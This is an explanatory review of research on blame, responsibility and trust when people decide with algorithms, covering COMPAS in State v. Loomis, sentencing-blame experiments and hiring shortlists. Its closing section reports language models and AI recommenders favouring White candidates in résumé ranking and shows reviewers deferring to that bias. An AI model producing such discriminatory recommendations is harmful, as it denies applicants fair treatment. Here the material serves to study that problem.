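The officer would bear 80 points of responsibility alone, and less with any partner. With a colleague, she bears 60. If an AI lowers her responsibility by only 10 points, to 70, she is held less responsible than she would be alone but more than with a colleague. An AI could also lower it to 60, as a colleague does. Her share of the total responsibility would still be larger than with a colleague, as long as observers held the AI less responsible than they would have held the colleague. The slider that Nyilasy and colleagues used would show 64 in both AI cases.

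The version in which an AI takes as much responsibility off the employee as a colleague does fits the MIT result better, because the AI and the human adviser had about the same effect there. If the same thing happened in the bank studies, people may have blamed the employee's partner less without blaming her any more than usual. The comparison is loose, though, because the MIT scenarios involved advisers, while the bank studies involved a partner who shared the decision. A human adviser may take less responsibility off the decision-maker than a partner would, which would make the adviser easier for an AI to match. A study could settle this by asking people to rate separately how much they blame each party when the employee works alone, with a colleague and with an AI.

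People may hold a tool's user less responsible only if they see the tool as intelligent. Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* reports on research about driving aids by Louis Longin's team, in which participants divided responsibility between the user and an AI assistant but not between the user and an instrument without AI. A bank that calls its scoring program "AI" might therefore slightly reduce the blame on the loan officer, even if an older program with a plainer name would produce the same scores.

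The slider also let participants divide responsibility only between the employee and the AI, so they could not assign any to the bank or the system's developer. In Joo's first study, where people could also choose the programmer, the company and the government, the AI's share averaged 8 percent. In the bank studies, it was between 35 and 52 percent. Some participants may have used "the AI" to mean the people who built or deployed it.

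For the same reason, it's hard to say what answer would have been sensible. Nyilasy and colleagues treat an even split as rational, because nothing in the story pointed to either member. That seems right for two human employees. But someone who believes that software can't deserve blame has a good reason to move the slider all the way to the human, and someone who thinks the bank should have tested the system can't express that with the slider. So a score of 64 doesn't by itself show that people were unfair to the employee.

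### Managers who take advice from an algorithm

In all these studies participants judged a mistake that had already happened. *Me and the Other. Why we can't blame the algorithm?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business in Poland, describes three experiments in which managers made the questionable decision themselves. More than 400 managers had to decide whether to use sensitive personal information about job candidates to make recruitment more effective. Some received the recommendation from an algorithm and others from the HR department. Managers took more responsibility for a possible ethical violation when the recommendation came from the algorithm. When the scenario involved no violation, the source of the advice made no difference.

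According to the university, managers can share responsibility with HR staff but not with an algorithm, because they see the staff as moral agents who understood what they were recommending. This is close to the explanation by perceived autonomy, but a simpler one is possible. HR staff are specialists with an official say in recruitment, so a manager who follows their advice may be blamed less if the decision turns out badly. An outside consultant with no standing in the company might have made managers feel just as responsible as the algorithm did.

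The managers also knew about the ethical problem when they made their choice, whereas the bank's employees learned of theirs from an audit. Someone who knowingly approves a questionable use of data can hardly say the software misled her. The results may not apply to a manager who approves a biased shortlist without noticing the bias.

A second article, *How artificial intelligence is reshaping accountability*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, covers Piotr Gaczek and Grzegorz Leszczyński's research on marketing decisions. Managers who relied directly on an AI's recommendations got more blame for bad outcomes than managers who relied on a human team that used AI. AI played a part in both cases, so the people in between presumably took some of the blame. This suggests that relying directly on an AI can increase both the amount and the share of blame a manager gets, at least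 when the alternative is a team of people. Managers who worked directly with the AI also felt more responsible and were less willing to make ethically questionable decisions.

The university calls this the "bright side" of AI in marketing. However, He, Ni and colleagues argue in *The Dark Side of Managing Human–AI Collaborations* that managing such collaborations can affect leaders' moral relativism, the view that right and wrong depend on one's standpoint, and raise the risk of unethical behaviour. They draw on experiments and field data from the United States and China. The experiments by Jolly and colleagues also linked less autonomy to worse conduct. The findings may differ because the Polish managers faced a clear dilemma and were free to say no. People who approve hundreds of routine recommendations a day seldom get such an obvious prompt to think about ethics.

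People may also accept responsibility more readily in an experiment than at work. Nobody in the bank studies risked losing a job or a bonus by moving the slider towards themselves. Bocian and Dong (2024), in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, found that people attribute moral responsibility to AI for their own transgressions but not for other people's. Study 4 by Nyilasy and colleagues weakly shows the same pattern. Participants assigned the AI 44 percent of the responsibility when they were on the team themselves and 36 percent when Jo was, though they favoured themselves just as much when the colleague was human. Gaczek now plans experiments in which professionals interact with real AI agents. The project summary, the National Science Centre's *Bridging the Responsibility Gap*, starts from the worry that managers will feel less accountable when they work with AI, the opposite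 of what the earlier studies found.

The machine's rank can also change how much blame people accept. Gall and Stanton (2024), in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less*, had 31 people guide aircraft past enemy fire in a simple air-traffic game. Each player held a two-star rank and received advice from AI teammates with one, two or three stars and either a human-like or a machine-like face. All the teammates made mistakes at the same rate. Players trusted the lower-ranked and more human-like teammates more, and accepted more of the blame when a mission with them failed. In earlier robot experiments that they review, people likewise took more responsibility for failures they shared with a robot subordinate or peer, but put more of it on a robot supervisor. The sample was very small, and losing aircraft in a game is very different from discriminating against job applicants.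 If the pattern holds at work, a recruiter would accept more blame for a biased list from software that her employer calls an assistant than for the same list from software whose scores she has orders to follow.

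## Judges who follow or reject an algorithm's advice

A sentencing judge has more freedom than most people who work with software. Nobody can order her to follow a risk score, and she has to explain the sentence she imposes. That freedom was central to the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), in which a defendant argued that his judge should not have considered his scores from COMPAS, a program that rates the risk of reoffending.

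Prosecutors said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with Loomis's results from COMPAS, a program that uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to score the risk of pretrial, general and violent reoffending, each from one to ten. Loomis's risk was high on all three. The scores compare a defendant with people who have similar histories, so they can identify a high-risk group but not a particular high-risk person. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should go to prison.

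The judge cited the scores anyway, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record on supervision, when ruling out probation. The judge sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

### Why Loomis lost

Loomis argued that he could not check the accuracy of COMPAS because its developer, Northpointe, kept the formula secret. He also argued that group data cannot justify an individual sentence and that COMPAS improperly took gender into account.

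Because the program's workings were secret, the two sides could not agree on how it used gender. Loomis believed it treated gender as a risk factor in itself, while the state said it only compared men with other men and women with other women. Both accepted that men reoffend more often on average, but Loomis argued that even an accurate generalisation can be an unlawful reason to punish one man. The court replied that a tool that ignored gender would misjudge both men and women, and that Loomis had not proved that the judge relied on gender.

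The first reply is serious because a difference in scores that reflects a real difference in risk is not obviously bias. The second sets a standard that hardly any defendant could meet. If nobody outside Northpointe knew how gender affected the score, the judge could not have known how much gender had affected the sentence.

The court then relied on judges' freedom to depart from the score. It expected them to use their discretion with each defendant, just as Wisconsin's corrections department expected its own staff to disagree with the tool in about 10 percent of cases. Judges could consider a score, but they could not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or treat it as the deciding factor in whether someone could be supervised safely in the community. They also had to name other factors that independently supported the sentence. Loomis's judge had said afterwards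 that without COMPAS the sentence "would have been exactly the same", and the court accepted this. In a separate opinion, Chief Justice Patience Roggensack stated the rule more plainly, writing that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it.

It is hard to check whether a judge has kept to that rule. A judge who relied on the score could sincerely believe that the other factors were enough. Those factors overlap with the score, because COMPAS is based largely on criminal history. Loomis's judge probably counted some of the same facts twice by using the score to corroborate a view of Loomis's record.

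The court discussed race, although it was not part of Loomis's challenge. It cited an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica, which Northpointe disputed, showing that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as higher-risk far more often than white defendants. The court's remedy was a written warning to judges that some studies had raised this concern, but a warning only helps if judges are willing to act on it.

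### Two predictions about blame

Many critics doubt that officials will use their freedom to disagree with an algorithm. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, draw two predictions from the work of ethicists and legal scholars. The first is that an official who follows a flawed score can pass some of the blame to it. The second is that an official who rejects a score and turns out to be wrong gets more blame than she would have for the same mistake if there had been no score.

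The legal scholar Harry Surden imagines a judge who releases a defendant despite a high risk score, and the defendant then commits a crime. The score is on record, so anyone can accuse the judge of ignoring a warning. Surden concludes that it's safer for the judge to adopt the recommendation. If he is right, judges may have little practical freedom to reject a score, even though the Wisconsin court relied on that freedom.

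Ozer and colleagues also describe research by Alex Albright on bail decisions in Kentucky. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made a lenient decision about 50 percent more likely. Albright suggests that judges expect to be blamed less for a wrong decision if they followed the recommendation. The judges may also have found the recommendation informative. If they did expect protection from blame, they could have been mistaken about how the public would react.

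### The drunk driver and the judge

Ozer and colleagues tested how the public reacts, using a story similar to Surden's. A judge grants probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then drives drunk again and kills a pedestrian. In one version, the judge decides alone. In the other six, the judge has advice from an algorithm, an experienced probation officer or both. The advice is either probation, which the judge accepts, or prison, which the judge rejects.

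Each participant read one version and rated how much each party was to blame, from 1 to 10. Unlike the slider in the bank studies, this scale let participants blame the algorithm more without blaming the judge less. The researchers combined two samples chosen to resemble the US population, of 923 and 1,842 people. They had preregistered the critics' predictions as their own hypothesis. They also expected a probation officer's advice to reduce the judge's blame about as much as an algorithm's, and advice from both to reduce it most.

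Judges who received an algorithm's advice were blamed more than judges who decided alone, by about 9 percent of the scale if they followed the advice and about 6 percent if they rejected it. Participants also blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they didn't blame the judge any less. It made no significant difference whether the advice came from the algorithm, the probation officer or both.

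The increase in blame for rejecting the algorithm does not by itself support the second prediction, because Surden's argument depends on the difference in blame between rejecting advice and following it. A judge who expects about the same blame either way has no reason to follow the score to avoid blame. The increases were also small (*d* between 0.16 and 0.28) and did not affect whether participants would vote for the judge. The versions with advice differed somewhat in wording from the one without, which might be enough to explain effects of this size.

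In March 2022 the researchers repeated the experiment with 1,423 new participants and only three versions, in which the judge decided alone, followed the algorithm or rejected it. Blame was again slightly higher in both versions with an algorithm, but neither increase was statistically significant. On average, then, the algorithm's advice probably makes little difference to how much people blame a judge for this kind of mistake.

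The average combines participants who judged differently depending on how much they trusted experts. Participants rated their trust in seven kinds of expert, which the article's abstract calls trust in elites. When the judge rejected the algorithm's advice, those who trusted experts most blamed the judge about 33 percent more than those who trusted them least. When the judge followed the advice, the most trusting participants blamed the judge about 17 percent less than the least trusting, though that difference was not significant. Trust in experts made little difference when the judge decided alone.

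Only a minority of participants trusted experts enough to blame a judge more for rejecting the algorithm than for deciding without one. Surden's worry may still be justified if such people are the ones who matter to a judge's career. A judge might care more about what colleagues and court administrators think than about what the average voter thinks.

Ozer and colleagues also found that people saw following the algorithm as a failure to do the job. Participants who read that the judge had followed it were more likely to say that the judge should have relied on personal judgement, and those who said so assigned more blame. Ozer and colleagues attribute about 66 percent of the effect of following the algorithm to this perception. However, the total effect in that experiment was tiny and not statistically significant, and the part attributed to this perception was 0.017 on a scale from 0 to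 1.

### The mistake that nobody sees

These experiments are about error rather than bias. Participants knew that the decision had ended in a death, but nothing in the story suggested that the algorithm or the judge treated any group unfairly.

A score biased against a group typically leads to a different mistake, jailing people who would not have reoffended. Ozer and colleagues could not study that mistake with their story because nobody, including a real judge, can know what a jailed person would have done if released. A judge who rejects a high score risks a visible failure if the person reoffends, while a judge who follows it may never learn that it was wrong. Judges could therefore have a strong incentive to follow a biased score, even if the public blames them equally for following or rejecting the algorithm's advice when a released person reoffends.

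The bail surveys by Lima and colleagues had similar results. In the first, a judge received advice from either an AI or another judge and always followed it. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the adviser, such as that it should take the blame. Other things being equal, they blamed an adviser who recommended jail about 0.9 points less on a seven-point scale than one who recommended release. In the second survey, where an AI or a human judge made the decision, the difference was about 1.1 points.

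The same surveys show which kinds of responsibility people assign more to a human than to an AI in the same role. These kinds have positive numbers in the table.

| Kind of responsibility | Human adviser compared with AI adviser | Human judge compared with AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Has the authority | +0.75 | +0.89 |
| Has the skills | +0.65 | +0.80 |
| Has the task | +0.33 | +0.28 |
| Should make sure it is done | +0.28 | +0.21 |
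| Should justify the advice or decision | +0.17 | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Caused the outcome | +0.12 (not significant) | +0.09 (not significant) |
| Deserves blame | +0.11 (not significant) | +0.03 (not significant) |
| Should compensate those harmed | +0.12 (not significant) | −0.05 (not significant) |
| Deserves praise | +0.13 (not significant) | +0.46 |

Lima and colleagues did not ask about the judge who took the advice, so their results cannot show whether blaming the AI reduced the judge's blame. Ozer and colleagues asked about both the judge and the AI, and found that it did not.

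Of all the kinds of responsibility, participants agreed most strongly that the adviser or judge should justify their recommendation or decision. They expected almost as much justification from an AI adviser as from a human one. COMPAS could not provide that justification in Loomis's case because Northpointe would not disclose how the software weighed the facts.

These results are also about single decisions. Participants read about eight defendants, one at a time, and were not told whether the program made more mistakes about some groups than others.

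### Bad advice and real money

Participants who rate a fictional judge give up nothing to do so, but in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), participants had to spend their own points to punish someone. First, 60 people chose between keeping 100 points, worth £4, and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a carbon-offset scheme. Some had read advice, written by another person or by GPT-4, that urged one choice or the other. A representative sample of 633 Americans could then spend up to 20 of their own points to punish the choices, and each point spent took three from the person who had made the choice.

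| Advice before a selfish choice | Points spent after human advice | Points spent after AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Be selfish | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Be generous | 6.21 | 6.03 |

Participants spent an average of 5.41 points punishing people who had been selfish without receiving advice. Following selfish advice reduced the punishment by about a fifth, and ignoring generous advice increased it by about an eighth. The critics predict both effects for judges. But human advice had the same effects, so AI advice gave no extra protection from punishment.

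The design may explain why Leib and colleagues found effects that Ozer and colleagues did not. Each participant in Leib's study judged every combination of advice and behaviour, which makes small differences easier to detect. The advice was also different, since "keep the money" is obviously selfish, whereas a forecast that a driver will behave may be reasonable and still turn out wrong. Judges also have an official duty to think independently, unlike someone dividing £4.

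The experiment also helps to interpret the bank studies. Leib and colleagues used a similar slider to divide responsibility between the decision-maker and the adviser. Participants gave selfish decision-makers a larger share of the responsibility when they had followed an AI rather than a person, but punished them equally in both cases. This fits the idea that people hold an AI partner less responsible than a human one, without holding the human decision-maker more responsible than usual.

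Keeping money from a climate charity is selfish, but it does not discriminate against anyone. Like the Polish managers, these people also knew what they were choosing, so the experiment gives little evidence about an official who doesn't realise the advice is biased.

### Handing over the decision

A judge who takes advice sees a recommendation about a particular defendant and then decides. Someone who delegates chooses who or what will decide, and the result takes effect without her considering it further. When things go wrong, people can accuse the judge of misjudging the case, but they can accuse the delegator only of choosing a bad delegate or of delegating something she should have done herself. The distinction can be unclear in practice, as with the Durham police officers who frequently followed their risk tool.

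*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment on delegation at a German university. Each of 149 participants tried to solve ten logic puzzles in five minutes, knowing only that the results would affect payments. They then chose whether another participant's bonus would depend on their own answers or on a delegate's. The delegate was another participant for one group and an algorithm for the other. The researchers programmed the algorithm to make as many mistakes as the people in the room.

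A randomly chosen puzzle then determined whether the affected participant got the bonus. That participant could raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to 40 points, with ten points worth €1. Affected participants chose an amount for each possible situation before learning which one had occurred.

| Whose answer counted | Average reward when the delegate was a person | Average reward when the delegate was an algorithm |
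|---|---|---|
| Own answer, correct | 20.28 | 23.78 |
| Delegate's answer, correct | 20.94 | 27.00 |
| Own answer, wrong | 7.29 | 8.53 |
| Delegate's answer, wrong | 8.26 | 12.96 |

Even people who caused a loss received a small reward on average, so less "punishment" here means a larger reward. People who delegated to an algorithm that failed received 4.43 points more than people in the same group whose own answer failed, a barely significant difference. Those who delegated to a person who failed received 0.97 points more, which was not significant. Feier and colleagues conclude that delegating to a machine may help people avoid punishment in a way that delegating to a person does not.

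That conclusion holds only if the advantage of delegating to a machine (4.43) is reliably larger than the advantage of delegating to a person (0.97), and the article does not report a test of this. A rough calculation from its published figures suggests that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. Delegating to the algorithm also earned 3.22 points more when the answer was correct, though this difference was not significant. Participants may have approved of using the algorithm whether or not it worked.

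Participants also did not try to exploit any such protection. Fifty-six percent delegated to the algorithm and 46 percent to a person, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those who thought they had made more mistakes on the puzzles were the most likely to delegate, which is sensible and has nothing to do with avoiding blame.

In the experiment, a wrong answer to a logic puzzle harmed one randomly matched person, and nobody had reason to suspect prejudice. Delegating to a system known to fail women more often than men would be a worse choice even if its overall error rate were the same, and the experiment does not show whether people would forgive that.

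Two surveys about public authorities address that question more closely, but their results differ. Tao, Wan and Wen (2024), in *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information*, asked 1,098 Chinese citizens about administrative errors and found that they blamed the government less if an AI had made or assisted the decision. Alon-Barkat and colleagues asked Dutch participants about discrimination, and they held public bodies just as responsible when it came from an algorithm. Perhaps people excuse an agency for a machine's ordinary mistakes but not for its discrimination. But the surveys also took place in very different political systems, so testing this explanation would require an experiment that varied only the kind of mistake.

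There is even less evidence on bias for individual officials. In the MIT scenarios, which involved apparent racial bias, an AI's contribution reduced the decision-maker's responsibility. A judge who follows a biased score might therefore be blamed somewhat less, although Ozer and colleagues did not find such a reduction for a judge whose mistake led to a death.

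## Trust in shortlists made by people and software together

Trust, unlike blame, is mainly about future decisions. Researchers can ask people how much they trust a source of advice (stated trust) or observe whether they act on the advice (trusting behaviour). In experiments on hiring, the two measures often give different results.

### One lopsided shortlist

*Trust in hybrid human‐automated decision‐support* (Kares, König and colleagues, 2023) describes two online experiments, mostly with psychology students. In the first, 170 people imagined managing human resources at a company with 103 applicants for a job, 52 men and 51 women. They received a shortlist of 12, with each candidate's photo and a brief profile. Some read that an HR employee had drawn it up, some that an automated system had, and the rest that the two had cooperated. The shortlist had either six men and six women or ten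 men and two women. (The article says "10 men and 10 women" for the second version, surely a misprint in a list of 12.) All the candidates met the job's requirements, and nothing in their profiles explained the imbalance.

Participants first accepted or rejected the shortlist, which measured their trusting behaviour. They then rated their trust from 1 to 5 by responding to statements, for example that they would completely trust the employee, the system or the team. A separate scale measured trustworthiness, meaning the qualities that might justify trust: ability, lack of bias, concern for the participant's interests, and transparency. The second experiment used the same procedure with 154 people, who were choosing employees for a bonus instead. The researchers expected people to trust a machine more with that task, because the task seems to call for strict rules.

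These are the average trust ratings, worked out from the published regression results.

| Who drew up the shortlist | Hiring, balanced list | Hiring, mostly male list | Bonuses, balanced list | Bonuses, mostly male list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HR employee | 2.92 | 2.46 | 3.35 | 2.80 |
| Automated system | 2.20 | 1.94 | 2.80 | 2.38 |
| Employee and system together | 2.93 | 2.52 | 3.45 | 3.06 |

Participants trusted the automated system least, even for bonuses. They trusted the team about as much as the employee alone. The gap in trust between the team and the system was fairly large in both experiments (*d* = 0.73 and 0.71), but the gap in trustworthiness was smaller (0.46 and 0.49).

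A mostly male list reduced trust, but the drop did not differ significantly by who had drawn up the list. Kares and colleagues had expected people to react more strongly to a human's biased list, partly because Bigman and colleagues had found more outrage at human discrimination. Only 22 to 38 people saw each version, so the results are weak evidence that people react to bias in the same way whatever its source. In the hiring experiment, the results are compatible with the team losing about 0.6 points more trust than the employee, or about 0.7 points less.

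Participants' decisions hardly reflected the trust they reported. In the hiring experiment, they rejected 36 percent of the employee's shortlists, 39 percent of the system's and 37 percent of the team's. For bonuses, participants rejected 27 percent of the employee's shortlists, 22 percent of the system's and 30 percent of the team's, though these differences could easily be due to chance.

The list's gender balance seems to have mattered more. According to the article's table, participants rejected 45 percent of the mostly male lists and 31 percent of the balanced ones in the hiring experiment, and 38 percent and 12 percent in the bonus experiment. (The main text gives percentages that do not match the table.) Kares and colleagues report neither difference as significant, but their test covered only the participants whose list came from the HR employee. With all three groups combined, chance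 alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one in the bonus experiment less than one time in a thousand.

One reason ratings and behaviour did not match may be that accepting a list took little trust. Participants could inspect the 12 candidates, who were all suitable, and lost nothing if the choice was bad. Their decision to accept or reject the list may have reflected their opinion of the candidates more than their opinion of whoever had picked them.

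People who received the team's shortlist also rated the employee and the system separately. They trusted the employee about as much as other participants trusted an employee working alone, and the system about as little as others trusted a system working alone. Trust in the team therefore matched trust in its more trusted member. However, participants did not know whether the employee had read all 103 applications or only glanced at the system's list and approved it. Kares and colleagues suggest that any human contribution, even simple monitoring, might be enough for this level of trust.

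### Twelve shortlists in a row

A single lopsided list could be an accident. In *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Langer, König and colleagues (2022) gave 121 people, nearly all psychology students, twelve shortlists in a row from either a colleague or an automated system. The company's stated goals included diversity, but the lists in rounds five to eight contained mostly men. Before round nine, participants received a message apologising for the imbalance and saying the problem had been solved.

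At the start, participants trusted the colleague more than the system. They thought the system was less able but also less biased, so they rated the two about equally trustworthy overall. When the lists became mostly male, trust in the colleague fell further than trust in the system, but it also recovered more after the apology.

Langer and colleagues had predicted the opposite reaction to the biased lists. In older research on equipment such as alarms, people quickly lost faith in a machine that made mistakes, because they had expected it to be almost perfect. The researchers suggest that people expect software to be consistent and impartial, so they may be slower to see its lopsided lists as unfair. The system also had less trust to lose. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because people saw the colleague and the system as equally trustworthy at first and the colleague as less trustworthy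 by the end.

Participants again behaved almost the same towards the colleague and the system. They accepted 73 percent of the colleague's lists in the first four rounds, 27 percent in the biased rounds and 73 percent afterwards. For the system, the figures were 69, 28 and 69 percent. The recovery doesn't show that apologies work, because everyone received the apology and the later lists were no longer mostly male. The message was also vague, so participants may have imagined extra training for the colleague and a repaired program for the system.

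Some participants also read at the start that their source of advice could make errors. This warning made trust in the software fall more steeply and recover more fully. But the pattern mostly disappeared when the researchers put back 77 people they had excluded for misremembering what they had seen or read, so it may not be reliable.

No group in this experiment received lists made by a person and a system together. If trust in a team follows trust in its human member, as the ratings in the study by Kares and colleagues suggest, a team that keeps producing biased lists might lose trust as sharply as a person would. Neither experiment tested this.

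### What applicants choose

In *Applicants' Fairness Perceptions of Algorithm-Driven Hiring Procedures*, people in the role of applicants saw hiring driven by an algorithm as less fair than hiring by humans, whether or not an algorithm helped them. Moritz, Witte and Gier-Reinartz (2024), in *In Algorithms We Trust?*, found that 416 participants trusted a process with both software and a human more than one with a human alone. Findings like these have led to advice for employers, and *A multi-stage HR-in-the-loop approach* (2025) recommends joint decisions by people and AI as one way to make selection seem fairer.

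Participants in an experiment with money at stake were harder to reassure. In *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*, Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke (2026) had 1,191 people in the United Kingdom write short job applications. Participants could then take a guaranteed £4 or apply, which paid £16 if their application scored highest in a group of four and nothing otherwise. Anyone who wanted only the highest average winnings would therefore apply if they thought their chance of winning was above one in four. Each person decided four times, once for each way of scoring the applications.

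| Who gave the final score | Men who applied | Women who applied |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 33.1% | 33.4% |
| Human who had seen GPT-4o's score | 32.4% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o, given the human's score | 31.0% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o alone | 30.0% | 28.8% |

The differences were all small. Involving a human only partly offset the effect of involving AI, and it helped more when the human made the final decision. Women applied significantly less often when GPT-4o made the final decision with human advice than when a human decided alone, but the difference was not significant for men.

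The drop came mainly from people who had avoided competition in an earlier arithmetic task. GPT-4o scored the women among them higher than any other group, yet they tended to apply less often when it was the only judge. The researchers knew this because they had every application scored, including those of people who chose not to apply. Distrust can also be a mistake, and in this case it would have kept some strong candidates from being considered.

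Applicants may also want a human involved for reasons other than improving their chances. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between two imaginary hiring systems, eight times each. The researchers varied each system's features independently and at random so that they could estimate how much each feature raised a system's chance of being chosen.

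| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the chance that people choose it, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30 to 10 percent of qualified applicants | 28.5 |
| AI screens and a human decides among the rest, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| A human reviews a rejection on request | 15.6 |
| Applicants can choose a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
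| The system gives a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 |

On average, people valued having a human decision-maker about as much as having 20 fewer of every 100 qualified applicants wrongly rejected. Because this is an average, it doesn't show what any one person would give up for a human decision. Even so, an employer could apparently win over about as many applicants by adding a recruiter as by making its system far more accurate. The bias audit mattered least, though it was the only feature aimed directly at unequal treatment of groups.

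An employer can make rejections by AI seem fairer by explaining them, without adding a person. In *Rejected by an AI?*, Malin, Fleiß and colleagues asked 921 Austrians to imagine being rejected after an unpleasant application process. On average, participants rated the fairness of the process 1.70 out of 5 when an AI gave no explanation, 2.10 when an AI explained why other candidates were better qualified, and 2.12 when a human recruiter gave no explanation.

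### The right to adjust a prediction

People who use software may also like having a human involved, especially when they are that human. Sele and Chugunova (*Putting a human in the loop*, 2024) tested this with 292 people, mostly students at ETH Zurich. Participants predicted how American high-school students had ranked in a national maths test, from 1 to 100, and earned more for accurate predictions. They saw nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject and family background, and chose whether to get an estimate from a statistical model or from another person, knowing that both were off by 15 to 20 ranks on average. The researchers had picked human estimates that were within two ranks of the model's.

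People who had to submit the estimate unchanged chose the algorithm 66 percent of the time, although the human was equally accurate. People who could adjust the estimate as much as they liked chose the algorithm 7 percentage points more often. The two groups aren't fully comparable, because people in the second group got the source they had chosen only 60 percent of the time. But the result agrees with earlier research in which people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify it a little.

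People who could adjust the estimates were also more confident in their predictions than people who could not, at 48 out of 100 compared with 41. But their predictions were slightly less accurate, off by an average of 18.0 ranks compared with 17.4. The difference in accuracy is statistically significant.

Participants changed 63 percent of the estimates, but they did not focus on the worst ones. They adjusted 60 percent of the estimates that were at least 26 ranks off and 64 percent of the others. They also moved the worst estimates less when they adjusted them (9.6 ranks, compared with 11.3 for the others). They were about equally likely to change an estimate whether or not it came from the algorithm, but they made smaller changes to the algorithm's estimates, a mild form of automation bias.

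The task gave participants little chance to do better, because they had only the nine facts that the model had already used and never learned how accurate their predictions were. They could not tell when a student had done far better than those facts would suggest. Reviewers can correct such cases only if they have information the model lacks, as a recruiter might after telephoning an applicant. The experiment also measured accuracy rather than bias, so it does not show whether the adjustments treated any group of students unfairly.

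### Trust and deserved trust

Trust is deserved when the person or system would do what people rely on it to do. In the Zurich experiment, the right to adjust an estimate raised confidence but slightly reduced accuracy, so the added confidence was not justified by better estimates. The shortlist experiments by Kares and colleagues raise a similar problem, because participants trusted a team of a person and a system more than a system alone without knowing whether the person had improved anything.

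In the invented example of the recruiter who swapped two names on a list of 60, her employer could truthfully tell applicants that a person makes the final decision. Many would probably trust the process more, perhaps as much as if she had read every application. But her change would have raised women's selection rate only from 50 to 58 percent of men's. The announcement might also discourage applicants, managers and regulators from looking more closely. Kares and colleagues acknowledge this danger, although they also suggest that organisations consider keeping a person involved to avoid negative reactions.

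Involving people can improve decisions. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) found that lists of candidates at a Danish job portal were fairest in terms of gender when recruiters combined software's recommendations with their own searches. The next section covers whether reviewers usually remove bias. The point about trust holds either way, because applicants seldom have the information to tell whether a reviewer helps.

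People may want a human involved for reasons other than accuracy. After the Zurich experiment, participants rated how often a human should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, from 0 for never to 100 for always. The average was 75, and half of them answered above 85. They may not have realised that human adjustments could make predictions worse, but they may also have wanted something else, such as a person who has to listen to them.

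The job seekers surveyed by Wang and colleagues give some support to that second reading. They valued an appeal about as much when the system wrongly rejected 10 percent of qualified applicants as when it rejected 30 percent, and the researchers could rule out all but a small change. If people valued an appeal only because it corrects mistakes, they should have valued it more at the higher error rate. The value they placed on human decision-making did not grow with the error rate either, though that test was less precise. Wang and colleagues connect these results to older research in which people judged a procedure fairer if they could have their say, even when it was too late to affect the decision.

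Applicants have good reasons to want a person to hear their case. An applicant with a two-year gap in her employment history can explain to a person that she was caring for a parent, which the software may have had no way to record. She can also ask for reasons and dispute them. Even if she is still rejected, somebody has considered her case and has to take responsibility for the decision. Offering this can make a hiring process better even if the process makes just as many mistakes.

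This argument supports an appeal more clearly than it supports a reviewer whom applicants never meet. The invented recruiter approves the list without hearing from anybody, so her review gives the rejected women no chance to speak. An appeal also has to be able to change the outcome, because people who ask for a hearing expect that. The job seekers in the survey read only that a human review was available, not how often it succeeded. They might have cared much less about it if they had known that reviewers almost never changed a decision.

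## Whether human reviewers correct biased recommendations

People who trust a decision because a person reviewed it assume that the reviewer would have caught any bias, and so do people who blame the reviewer when the decision turns out to be biased. The students in the experiments by Kares and colleagues, who trusted a team more than software alone, may have assumed this too.

Human review can fail in three ways. Reviewers may defer to the software and pass on whatever bias it has. They may follow it selectively, accepting recommendations that fit their existing beliefs and questioning the others. They may also add bias to a fair recommendation. Telling reviewers to override the software more often could reduce discrimination if they tend to defer to it, but could do more harm if they are prejudiced.

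### Shortlists that lean the AI's way

Automation bias means deferring to an automated system without checking it enough, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as persisting with new AI tools. In older research on aviation and similar work, people acted on a machine's bad advice and overlooked problems it failed to flag. Both errors can let bias through. A recruiter may accept an undeserved high score or never look at an applicant whom the software left off the list.

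Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this by having 528 people in the United States screen résumés for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and pick three candidates to interview. Two candidates were White men and two were men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant chose him. Every remaining shortlist therefore had two candidates from one group and one from the other.

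The first round had no recommendations. The other three came in random order, one each with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations. The severely biased AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. For moderate bias, the researchers either copied or reversed the rate at which three real language models had favoured White candidates when ranking résumés.

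The table shows the estimated share of shortlists with a White majority. The share of the AI's recommendations that favoured White candidates is in brackets.

| AI's recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% (50%) | 54% (50%) |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 75% (74%) | 70% (77%) |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 25% (26%) | 23% (24%) |
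| Severe bias towards White candidates | 90% (100%) | 85% (100%) |
| Severe bias towards the other group | 9% (0%) | 14% (0%) |

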